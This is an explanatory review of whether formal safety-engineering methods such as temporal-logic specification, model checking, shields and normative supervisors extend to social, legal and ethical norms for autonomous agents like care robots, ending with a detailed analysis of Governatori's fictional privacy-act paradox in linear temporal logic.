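# Whether safety engineering methods extend to wider norm compliance in autonomous agents

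## Safety constraints, norms and the methods at issue

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a care robot, a driverless car or a software assistant. To keep such agents from doing harm, engineers state precisely what must not happen, prove before deployment that it cannot, and block actions that would cause it. Most of this work concerns safety constraints, which require an agent to avoid a harmful state or action, such as a collision. But the people around an agent also expect it to respect other kinds of norms. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, or about what counts as what. Norms can come from law, custom, ethics or an organisation's policy. The question is whether the methods engineers developed for safety constraints also work for this much wider class of rules.

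Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked nursing home residents, staff and relatives about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. Everyone worried about falls and collisions, but they also had demands unrelated to injury. One resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another insisted that it must not enter without permission. A caregiver didn't want the robot to talk about family or health in the hallway. A robot that never hits anyone may still enter a bedroom uninvited or repeat a diagnosis to a visitor. Some norms are also legal requirements. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes a case in which a resident asks the robot about a neighbour's fall, and US health privacy rules forbid it to answer.

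Doing well on safety does not seem to lead to doing well on other norms. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests current AI models in control of a simulated household robot and scores safety and household norms separately, with 100 episodes for each. In one safety episode, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice, and the robot has to move the cup out of reach. The norm episodes follow a Korean family's New Year customs, such as serving elders before children. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86% of the safety episodes and 82% of the norm episodes; Claude Fable 5.2 passed 79% and 87%. Gaps of that size over 100 episodes could be partly noise, but they do not support using one score as a proxy for the other.

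### Runs, safety and liveness

All the methods describe behaviour in terms of runs. A run is one complete sequence of an agent's states and actions. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state for ever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property when every run it can produce is in the set.

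If a run violates a safety property, it does so within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. More exactly, a set of runs P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some number i such that every run that starts with the first i steps of σ is also outside P. For example, "the robot never enters a bedroom without knocking first" is a safety property, because once the robot has entered without knocking, nothing it does later can make that run satisfy the property.

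A liveness property is one that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, because every such stretch can continue in a way that satisfies the property. "Every resident who calls for help eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, since a robot that has not answered after an hour may still do so. If the robot must answer within five minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a robot that misses the deadline has violated it, whatever it does later.

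The word "safety" is misleading here, because the definition doesn't mention harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first come, first served, and a robot that hands out lunches in the wrong order violates that safety property without endangering anybody. Some of the extension from safety constraints to other norms therefore needs no new mathematics. The mathematics depends on violations being visible in a single run, at an identifiable point, and the hard cases are norms whose violations are not.

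### Linear temporal logic

Engineers usually write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about runs. An LTL formula starts from simple propositions that are true or false in each state, such as *collision* or *docked*. It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Four short formulas show the main ones:

- G ¬*collision*: always, at every step, there is no collision.
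- F *docked*: eventually, now or at some later step, the robot is in its charging dock.
- G (*knock* → X *wait*): whenever the robot knocks, it waits at the next step.
- ¬*enter* U *permitted*: the robot does not enter until it has permission.

The formulas with G express safety properties, and F *docked* expresses a liveness property. The last formula combines the two, because the operator U requires that permission eventually comes. If the resident never answers and the robot waits in the hallway forever, the formula is false, although the robot has done nothing wrong. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a mixed property, with a safety half (no entry before permission) and a liveness half (permission eventually comes), and they prove that every property splits in this way. The resident wanted only the safety half, so an engineer has to add an alternative for the case in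 which the robot never enters: (¬*enter* U *permitted*) ∨ G ¬*enter*.

### Specification, model checking and enforcement

The first method, specification, means writing down the formula. This requires deciding what every vague word in the original demand means. For "permission", that includes deciding whether a nod counts and whether yesterday's permission still holds today.

Model checking verifies a system against its specification before deployment. Engineers build a finite model of the system, and a program called a model checker searches all the model's possible runs for one that violates the specification. If the checker finds one, it outputs that run, so the engineers can see exactly how the failure happens. If none exists, the specification holds for every run of the model, including those no tester would have thought of. This result applies to the real system only as far as the model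 is faithful to it. The same tools can also check the rules themselves. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of a home-care robot's written rules that found two rules about calling emergency services that no robot could always obey together.

Many agents now learn their behaviour by trial and error, and engineers cannot easily model what a large learned controller will do. Runtime enforcement avoids this problem by acting while the agent runs, without a model of the agent's inner workings. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, define an enforcer as a component that observes a system's execution and modifies its behaviour to comply with a specification. Their enforcer applies ethical rules to a robot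 that helps diabetes patients in rehabilitation. However, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* points out that a monitor that only observes a system can use only the steps taken so far, whereas a prover can analyse every run the system might produce, and this limits what monitors can enforce.

The best-known enforcer for learning agents is the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety specification and a rough, finite model of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. They treat the problem as a game. At each turn the environment makes any move the model allows and the agent replies with an action, and the agent loses if the specification is ever violated. An algorithm finds all the positions from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits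 exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent within these positions.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 litre a second flow out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. No limit has been broken at that point, but opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, as much as 6 litres, and the tank could fill up if nobody draws water. Unlike a simple alarm, the shield blocks an action because of what the action could cause.

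A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice with a permitted action. In the second arrangement, the shield has to stay on after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices itself. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification and block an action only when it could lead to a violation under the model. Both results are relative to the model, so neither is guaranteed if water flows in at 3 litres a second, a rate the model excludes. The construction covers only safety properties. Later work, such as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), addresses shields that preserve liveness requirements.

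### The labelled Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. For example, pushing a bedroom door that sometimes sticks might take the robot from the corridor into the room with probability 0.9 and leave it in the corridor with probability 0.1. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent uses trial and error to find a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every state. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time.

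A labelled Markov decision process adds to each state a list of the simple propositions that are true in it, such as *bedroom* and *occupied*. As the agent moves between states, it produces a sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that sequence. Engineers can then train a policy to maximise the probability that the formula is true, or put a shield around the agent.

The labels also limit which norms a formula can express. If no label records whether the resident gave permission, an invited entry and an uninvited one produce the same sequence of labels, and no formula can distinguish them. A bumper sensor supplies the label for a collision, but a label for permission requires a component that recognises consent, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that component.

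### Kinds of norm

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) sets out the vocabulary of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, for use with learning agents. The basic element is a conditional obligation, O(p|q), which means that p is obligatory when q is true. For example, the robot must knock when the door is closed. A prohibition is an obligation to do the opposite, so "must not enter" means the same as "must stay out".

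Permission can be weak or strong. An agent has weak permission to do anything that no norm forbids, so a robot may hum in the corridor if there is no rule against humming. Strong permission is explicit and makes an exception to a prohibition, as when a resident tells the robot it may come straight in from now on. An agent cannot violate either kind of permission, so a robot that is allowed to enter does nothing wrong by staying outside.

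Constitutive norms specify that one thing counts as another in a given context, rather than ordering anything. In Neufeld's example, accessing a certain file counts as violating patient privacy. Suppose the only other rule is a ban on violating patient privacy, and the log shows that the robot opened the file. Without the constitutive norm, there would be no violation to find, because nothing would connect opening the file to the ban. Much of the law has this two-step form, in which one rule defines what counts as an act and another regulates that act.

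Most norms also have exceptions, and the exceptions can have exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) takes up a much-used rule in which a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them after all. A norm that holds only until an exception or a stronger norm overrides it is defeasible. Defeasible norms are awkward to specify because a new fact can reverse the verdict on the same action.

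A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent has violated another obligation. The standard example is James Forrester's "gentle murder" (1984), which has three premises: Smith must not kill Jones; if Smith does kill Jones, Smith must do it gently; and Smith kills Jones. Intuitively, these are consistent, since Smith did something terrible and should at least have spared Jones the pain. In the simplest deontic logic, however, they lead to a contradiction. The second and third premises imply that Smith must kill Jones gently. Killing gently entails killing, and in this logic whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. Smith must therefore kill Jones, which contradicts the first premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that sets of sentences that seem consistent in ordinary language turn out to be inconsistent in many systems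 of deontic logic.

Milder versions are common in a nursing home. The robot must not enter a room uninvited; if it has, it must apologise and leave. The LTL formula G ¬*uninvited* is false for the whole run once the robot has entered uninvited, whatever it does next. A robot that apologises and leaves therefore violates the formula just as much as one that stays.

### Three answers

Researchers have given three answers to the question of whether safety methods carry over to norms. The answers are compatible because they can hold for different norms, and the disagreement is over how many norms each one covers.

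*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, argues with qualifications that the methods carry over once the norms are rewritten as constraints. The paper uses LTL to describe the runs in which no norm is violated, and such a formula can be used directly in a shield. It gives up on finding an LTL operator that means "it is obligatory that", since logicians have disputed whether one is possible. Exceptions and constitutive norms can be expressed this way, but norms about actions are difficult to rewrite, and contrary-to-duty obligations are more difficult still.

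Another answer is that the methods carry over only if a separate normative reasoner runs alongside the agent. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" is one such reasoner. At each step it translates the current state and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives which actions comply. The agent chooses among those, and if no action complies, the supervisor returns the lesser evil. This is an advantage over a shield, which has no action to return once violation is unavoidable. However, the theorem prover has to run while the agent acts, and the supervisor checks only one step at a time, so it does not plan ahead the way the shield on the water tank does.

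The last answer is that these methods cannot handle some norms. Neufeld finds sets of norms that LTL cannot represent at all. Schneider shows that restrictions on information flow, meaning on what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour, are not properties of single runs, so no monitor of single runs can enforce exactly those restrictions. Keeping the diagnosis from the visitor is one such restriction. Suppose the robot tells visitors "he's well" whenever that is true and "I can't discuss that" otherwise. It never repeats a diagnosis, but a visitor who knows this pattern learns from the refusal that something is wrong. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the robot said with what it would have said if the patient were well.

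## What distinguishes safety constraints from other norms

"Safety" has two meanings that are often confused. To engineers, it concerns harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. In formal methods, a requirement counts as a safety requirement, whatever its subject, if every violation can be identified at a definite point and cannot be undone. Rushby warns in a footnote to *Critical System Properties* (1993) that the formal term has no special connection to the concerns of safety engineers.

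Four rules for a care robot show how the two meanings cross:

| Rule | Does it concern harm? | Is it a safety property? |
|---|---|---|
| Never strike a patient | Yes | Yes |
| Call a nurse within two minutes of a fall | Yes | Yes, because of the deadline |
| Do not enter a bedroom uninvited | No | Yes |
| Give patients equal attention | Not directly | Not as worded |

A safety property can demand action if it has a deadline, as the nurse rule does. People usually want a deadline anyway because, as *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) observes, "eventually" is not very useful. A robot that never moves will never strike a patient or enter a bedroom, but it will break the nurse rule two minutes after a fall.

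The rule that the robot may enter a bedroom only with the resident's permission has nothing to do with injury, yet it has the same form as a standard safety device, the interlock. Rushby describes interlocks as mechanisms that control sequence, for instance by preventing event A until event B has taken place. In the bedroom rule, A is the robot's entry and B is the resident's permission.

Equal attention is different because the robot doesn't break the rule at any particular moment. A patient it neglected today may get the time back tomorrow. An engineer could turn the rule into a safety property by setting a limit, such as requiring that no patient's running total fall more than thirty minutes behind another's, but choosing that limit means deciding what fairness requires.

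The table omits requirements that concern harm but are not safety properties, mainly limits on failure rates. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation. A crash in the first hour doesn't show that a system misses this target, since the target concerns the average over many runs. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) starts from a similar requirement, that the mean number of steps before the first "bad thing" exceed some number n. Replacing "mean" with "minimum" and letting n go to infinity gives a safety property. Statistical requirements like these are therefore weaker than requiring that the bad thing never happen.

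So the form of a rule does not distinguish safety constraints from other norms. Researchers have proposed several other differences, and we should check whether safety engineering really lacks the feature each one describes.

### Violations and what follows them

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argues that obligations and prohibitions differ from other constraints because agents can violate them without breaking the system. The resulting situation is illegal but still possible. The law may also let the violator compensate for the violation. In a privacy act Governatori invents as an example, illegally collecting data is excused if the data is destroyed without being read. He counts this outcome as legal, though less ideal than never having collected the data.

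Sifakis similarly distinguishes physical constraints, which are inviolable, from norms, which are "enforceable but not absolute". A car can run a red light, for example, but cannot drive through a concrete barrier. Safety constraints, unlike physical ones, can be violated. A robot arm needs a constraint against hitting a patient because it is physically able to hit one. Sifakis classes safety separately, as a goal that the agent must maintain at all times.

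Safety engineers also plan for what happens after something goes wrong. They distinguish a mishap, such as a mid-air collision, from a hazard, which is a state that can lead to one. In Rushby's example, the hazard for air traffic control is two planes coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers can lose that separation and restore it with nobody hurt. Some systems must be "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", meaning that they stay fully operational after each of the first two failures and at least reach a safe state after the third. Designers can also give each component a failure specification, which is close in structure to a contrary-to-duty obligation because it states how the component must behave when it cannot meet its normal specification.

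A robot that enters a degraded mode, such as slowing down after a sensor fault, wrongs nobody and so owes nobody anything. If it walks in on a resident, however, it owes that resident an apology, and how badly it has behaved depends partly on whether it gives one. Safety properties cannot represent this, because the bad thing they rule out is what *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) calls irremediable, whereas compensation remedies a violation at least partly. An engineer can write "do not enter uninvited, or else apologise within a minute", which is again a safety property. But a robot that barges in and apologises satisfies that formula just as well as one that waits at the door, so the formula no longer records that waiting is better. Safety constraints and norms can both be violated, but they differ in whether a violation leaves the agent owing someone something and whether some violations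 count as better than others.

### Exceptions, priorities and permissions

Traffic rules are a familiar example of norms with exceptions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, considers the rule that a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A human driver understands how the two parts fit together, but a machine also needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding, what counts as unsafe, and that the permission takes priority over the ban.

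Safety requirements conflict with one another too. A fire suppression system reduces one hazard but introduces another because it may go off by accident. The ISO/IEC guide warns standard-writers to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create an intolerable new one. Engineers can usually settle such conflicts at the design stage and give the machine one consistent set of limits. A care robot's norms come from legislators, managers and residents who never coordinated their rules, and any of them may add an exception after the robot is in service. Safety requirements and norms both have exceptions and priorities, but conflicts between norms are much harder to resolve fully before deployment.

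Permissions are a stronger candidate for a real difference. Governatori insists that a formalism for real norms must treat both obligations and permissions as "first class citizens", although a specification that only lists violations seems able to omit permissions, since nobody can violate one. One reason to include them is that a permission can cancel a prohibition, as at the red light. Another is that some rules depend on whether an act was permitted, regardless of whether anyone performed it. Suppose that a relative who may take a resident out for the day may also collect the resident's medication. To apply this rule, the robot has to know whether the relative had permission for the outing, which it can't learn by watching them leave together.

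Safety engineering has little that corresponds to this. A shield's list of allowed actions contains whatever the specification does not rule out, which amounts to weak permission. The nearest equivalent is in computer security, where *Assurance of System Safety* quotes one definition that includes the availability of authorised actions on demand. Under that definition, a system that refuses an authorised user has failed, whereas a safety analysis would usually count the refusal as harmless.

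### Facts that rules create

Constitutive norms, which make one thing count as another, are supposedly another feature peculiar to law and custom. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning agents, traces the idea to the philosopher John Searle, who held that such norms create institutional facts from brute ones. For example, a resident's nod is a brute fact, and a norm that counts nodding as consenting makes it an institutional fact that the resident gave consent.

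Engineers often write definitions of this kind. Neufeld's example contains one, "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe", and the two-mile separation between planes is another. Accident data can show that a safety definition is wrong. If planes that kept the required distance still collided, for example, the distance would be too short. But no measurement could show that a nursing home was wrong to count a nod as consent. An engineer has to ask the home what counts as consent, and another home may give a different answer without either being mistaken.

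Whether an agent has violated a norm can also depend on what its knowledge base contains. Under the thesis's definition, an agent violates an obligation if the obligation applies and the knowledge base does not establish that the required thing happened. It violates a prohibition only if the knowledge base establishes that the forbidden thing happened. A robot with no record of knocking has therefore violated a duty to knock, but having no record of entering does not violate a ban on entry. Under this definition, the choice of what to log partly determines which violations there are.

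### Words that need interpretation

Many norms contain words like "reasonable" or "appropriate", and even plain words can be hard to apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1958 with a rule banning vehicles from a park. As Frederick Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* recounts, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars, and around it a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, gives the example of a scooter rider who decides that the rule covers only vehicles that endanger pedestrians, rides in, and is fined by a police officer who reads it differently. Hart's opponent Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would ban a military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. He concluded that the words of a rule never settle a case by themselves, because the reader also needs to know the rule's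 purpose.

Lawyers call this feature of rules open texture, and they disagree about its source. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the phrase to mean that words can become vague in extreme hypothetical cases, while Hart mainly argued on policy grounds that judges should have some discretion. If so, a more precise definition of "vehicle" would not fix the problem, because the room for judgement is deliberate. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law has to be open-textured or that its rules must always allow new exceptions. If he is right, an institution can choose to apply some of its rules strictly as written, and those rules are the easiest to give to a machine.

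British safety law centres on an open-textured term, requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for its own inspectors, explains the term using a 1949 court judgment, under which an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. For cases in between, the regulator states that there is no simple formula and the decision takes judgement. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice.

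Safety constraints can be vague too, so the more important difference is when someone has to interpret the vague term. People can decide in advance what is reasonably practicable and set a maximum speed for the robot's arm, which the robot obeys without interpreting anything. If they are unsure, they can choose a lower speed and accept slower work. It is much harder to settle in advance what "Do not disturb residents unreasonably" requires, because that depends on who is asleep, how ill they are and how urgent the message is. There is also no cautious option, because a robot that stays away too often neglects people. Some safety problems lack a cautious option too. Rushby's example is aircraft flight control, where there is no safe alternative to normal service. But a safe fallback such as stopping is common in robotics, and many social norms have no equivalent.

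### Disagreement and change

People disagree about norms and revise them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan's *Reasoning about Normative Update* recommends keeping norms separate from the description of an agent's physical environment, partly because norms typically change more often.

Safety standards also change, partly for the same reasons. The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society", and calls for a review of that level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. The British regulator says that its standard does not mean zero risk and that accidents will sometimes happen even where an employer has complied. It reports in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that its consultation on criteria for tolerable risk drew over 150 responses, most of them favourable. Practitioners still argue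 about how to use such criteria, as the industrial risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues do in their critique *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

People who argue about tolerable risk tend to agree that fewer injuries are better, and disagree about how much to give up for the reduction. The nursing home residents who disagreed about whether a robot may knock and walk in had no such common scale. A separate setting for each resident solves that case, but not cases in which one rule binds everybody, such as the temperature of a shared room.

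*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) sets out rules for an office building in which software agents negotiate over cooling. The normal summer range is 21 to 26°C, and the tenants' agent may relax it by one degree in exchange for payment. An absolute ceiling of 28°C protects occupants who have no part in the negotiation. Changing the ceiling requires notice, consent from every class of party and a human signature. Ghoroghi calls the figure a political choice rather than a physical constant, though it works the same way as the safety limits on the cooling plant. A machine can enforce a contested norm as firmly as a safety limit once someone with the authority to set the norm has done so.

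### Blocking violations or sanctioning them

The two broad ways to make agents respect a norm are regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and sanctioning, which detects violations and penalizes them. Alechina and colleagues formalize both. In their model, a norm consists of a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. For the nurse rule, the condition would be a fall, the obligation the call, the deadline the two-minute mark and the sanction perhaps an incident report. If the deadline passes before the call, the sanction becomes true in that state. They give regimented norms a special sanction and delete every run that contains it from the model. Ordinary sanctions work like fines and leave the run in place. A model checker can then determine whether an agent can reach its goal without sanctions, or whether it can do something undesirable without incurring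 at least a given penalty.

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) describes regimentation slightly differently, with a forbidden move returning the agent to the state it was in before the move. For example, a robot that tries the bedroom door stays in the corridor.

The word "enforcement" can confuse here because it has two meanings. In research on multi-agent systems, it usually means sanctioning. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing language-model agents that can report one another's violations, with removal as the penalty. Alechina and colleagues use enforcement in this sense as the opposite of regimentation. In runtime enforcement, the word means prevention, so a shield regiments its specification, at least as long as its model of the environment is right.

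Safety engineers prefer prevention where possible. The ISO/IEC guide ranks measures against risk in a fixed order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It uses this order because guards can fail and users may not follow the information. But instructions to users are norms that can be broken, so safety engineering also relies on such norms.

One good argument for leaving some of a robot's norms breakable is that emergencies can require breaking them. A robot that cannot enter a home uninvited cannot help a resident who has collapsed and can't answer the door. Its designers could add an exception for collapses, but they couldn't add exceptions for emergencies they hadn't thought of. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) proposes penalties that reflect how serious each violation is, so that a self-driving car can accept a lesser violation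 when the stakes are high. An agent that ignores the rules and takes the shortest plan cannot weigh violations this way, because it treats a plan with several grave infractions as just as good as a plan of the same length with one trivial infraction.

Prevention also means that when the enforcer makes an error, it wrongly refuses an action or wrongly permits one. In Ghoroghi's example, a building's operator proposes to cut cooling on a hot afternoon. The thermal model predicts a peak of 27.5°C with a margin of error of one degree, and the system refuses because the peak could reach 28.5°C. The operator then cools the building beforehand and proposes a smaller cut, which the system accepts because the worst case is now 27.9°C. The first refusal might have been a mistake if a faulty sensor had inflated the margin, so Ghoroghi adds a log, an appeal to human adjudicators and compensation for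 errors.

Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, asks how far a community can rely on regulating technologies if it wants citizens who do the right thing for the right reasons. This concern is a weak reason to let a robot break rules, since its restraint has little moral value. The concern matters more when the robot controls people, for instance by refusing to bring a resident a second glass of wine.

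Some AI agents keep no memory between sessions and lose little socially by misbehaving, so sanctions may not deter them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, therefore uses sanctions to contain such agents, for example by limiting how fast they can act. It also quarantines agents with software faults before punishing them. To deter misbehavior, sanctions may have to affect the agent's operator.

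Ghoroghi blocks violations when the harm is immediate, falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and can be checked quickly enough in advance. Later audits and sanctions enforce the building's carbon budget, since one afternoon's emissions are small and the forecast is uncertain. By these criteria, a care robot's controller should stop the robot from hitting a patient, while the home can check at the end of the week whether patients received equal attention. Uninvited entry is harder to classify. The intrusion is immediate, but the check is only as reliable as the robot's ability to recognise consent, and wrongly refusing to enter could leave someone lying on the floor.

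## Can temporal logic express obligations and permissions?

Someone has to write a norm as a formula before engineers can block violations or audit them afterwards. Much of the experience with this comes from companies that have to show their procedures follow privacy or banking law. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a systematic review, reports that LTL seems to be the most popular language for such rules, and that researchers still argue about whether it is suitable. Critics point out that LTL has no built-in notion of obligation, prohibition or permission, so its users have to build substitutes, and the obvious ones can give wrong answers.

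### A privacy act with three sections

Critics of LTL often cite Governatori's fictional privacy act, whose clauses have the same logical structure as clauses in Australian privacy law. The act has three sections, and the letters stand for the propositions in the formulas below:

- Nobody may collect personal information (*A*) without a court order (*C*).
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (*B*) is a defence against the illegal collection.
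- Nobody may collect medical information (*D*) unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Under the act, no information is both personal and medical. Suppose a firm without a court order collects some of each and then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction makes up for the illegal collection, but it doesn't mean that the firm had permission all along, because then there would have been nothing to make up for. Without permission, the firm was also subject to the ban on collecting medical information, and the act offers no way to make up for breaking it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

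### From obligations to G and F

A maintenance obligation requires something to hold at every moment while the obligation is in force, whereas an achievement obligation requires it to hold at least once in that period. Prohibitions are usually maintenance obligations. For example, a firm that must not collect data must refrain the whole time. A duty to destroy data is an achievement obligation, because destroying the data once is enough.

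G ("always") and F ("eventually") look like natural matches. Hashmi (2015), in *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks*, gives fuller versions, in which τ is the event that triggers the obligation, φ is what it requires and δ is the deadline:

- Maintenance: G (τ → (φ U δ)). After the trigger, φ holds until the deadline.
- Achievement: G (τ → ¬(¬φ U δ)). After the trigger, φ does not stay false all the way to the deadline.

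Permission is harder to express in temporal logic than obligation. An act is weakly permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. G ("always") and F ("eventually") are related in the same way, since "eventually *p*" means "not always not *p*". So if G stands for obligation, F seems to stand for permission, and "*A* is permitted" becomes F *A*, which means that *A* will happen at some point. Governatori had doubts about this step and said he was suspending judgement on it, but he went ahead with it.

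He then had to deal with exceptions. A flat ban, G ¬*A*, contradicts the permission F *A* whenever there is a court order, so he restricted the ban to cases without one. He likewise restricted the ban for medical information to cases where "*A* is permitted" is false. He wrote that permission as F *A*, so its negation is G ¬*A*.

Compensation needed a new operator. The obvious formula would begin "if *A* never happens and *A* happens, then …", because a violation consists of a prohibition together with the prohibited act. No run can meet that condition, so the duty to compensate would never arise. Governatori therefore defined ¬*A* ⊗ *B* to be true if *A* never happens, or if *A* happens at some step and *B* happens at that step or later. This gave him four formulas:

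| Formula | Intended norm | When the formula is true |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*) | Without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it unread | There is a court order, or *A* never happens, or *A* happens and *B* happens then or later |
| N2: *C* → F *A* | With a court order, you may collect personal information | There is no court order, or *A* happens at some point |
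| N3: G ¬*A* → G ¬*D* | Do not collect medical information unless you may collect personal information | *D* never happens, or *A* happens at some point |
| N4: F *A* → F *D* | If you may collect personal information, you may collect medical information | *A* never happens, or *D* happens at some point |

### How the illegal run gets through

The firm's behaviour can be modelled as a run in which there is never a court order. In the first state, the firm collects both kinds of information, so ¬*C*, *A* and *D* are true. In the second state, it destroys the personal information, so *B* is true. Nothing relevant happens after that.

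N1 is true in the first state because *A* happens there and *B* follows. N2 is true because there is no court order, so its condition is not met. N3 bans medical collection only on runs where *A* never happens. *A* happens on this run, so N3 is true regardless of *D*. N4 requires *D* to happen if *A* does, and it is true because the firm has collected medical information. Nobody collects anything from the second state onwards, and all four formulas are true there too. The firm has therefore complied with the act under this formalisation.

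Only N3, of the four formulas, was meant to prohibit the medical collection. It should check whether the firm was permitted to collect personal information, but it checks whether the firm ever did. The firm's other offence, collecting personal information, therefore satisfies N3. If the firm had collected only medical information, N3 would have been false and exposed the violation.

Some behaviour that the act allows also violates the formulas. Suppose the firm illegally collects personal information, destroys it unread and never collects medical information. The act excuses this, but N4 is false because *D* never happens. N2 is also false for a firm that obtains a court order and then decides not to use it. Governatori notes that N3 and N4 together make F *A* and F *D* equivalent, a side effect he calls harmless for his purpose. But it means a firm can satisfy the formulas only by collecting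 both kinds of information at some point or neither, which the act does not require.

### The reply: describe the runs instead

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) argue that the problem lies in how norms are translated into temporal logic rather than in the logic itself. "*A* is permitted" and "*A* will eventually happen" have different meanings, they argue, so a formalisation that equates them was bound to fail. Governatori's own analysis partly supports this, since he points out that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, which has no temporal operators. A firm that has compensated for a violation ends up in a state that is still legal in some sense. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the violation counts as permitted. The paradox therefore seems to come from how both logics define permission rather than from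 anything specific to time.

Alechina and colleagues do not translate the act norm by norm. They describe the runs that the act as a whole accepts or rejects, using three formulas in ordinary LTL:

- Fully compliant: G (*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*)). At every step there is a court order, or the firm collects nothing.
- Weakly compliant: F (¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G ((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F *B*) ∧ G (¬*C* → ¬*D*). The firm collects personal information without an order at least once, *B* follows each time, and the firm never collects medical information without an order.
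- Violating: F (¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F *B*))). At some step without an order, the firm collects medical information, or it collects personal information and *B* never follows.

Every possible run satisfies exactly one of these. A run is violating if it contains an unauthorised collection of medical information or an uncompensated collection of personal information. Any other run is weakly compliant if it contains an unauthorised collection of personal information, and fully compliant if it does not. The run that satisfied N1 to N4 is violating, because *D* is true in its first state and *C* is not.

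None of the formulas contains a symbol for permission. The court order lifts both bans, so *C* appears wherever either ban would otherwise apply. The three classes also separate compensated violations from full compliance. Alechina, Logan and Dastani's article in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) suggests treating weak compliance as a small violation that deserves a small sanction.

### Who works out which runs comply

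Before this reply appeared, Governatori had conceded that his example refutes only one formalisation, not LTL itself, because someone could collect all the runs that break no norm and write formulas to fit them. He considered this useless, partly because people would have to work out which norms apply when, and which runs violate them, before using LTL. He also argued that if the formulas come from a system's own runs, checking the system against them will always succeed, so the check is uninformative.

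The three formulas above avoid the problem of uninformative checks because they come from the text of the act, and a model checker can test any firm's procedures against them, including procedures that fail. But Governatori is right that people did the legal reasoning. To write the ban on medical information as G (¬*C* → ¬*D*), they first had to infer that only a court order gives permission to collect personal information, and that destroying the data afterwards does not. The approach in effect depends on an oracle, a source outside LTL that already identifies which runs comply.

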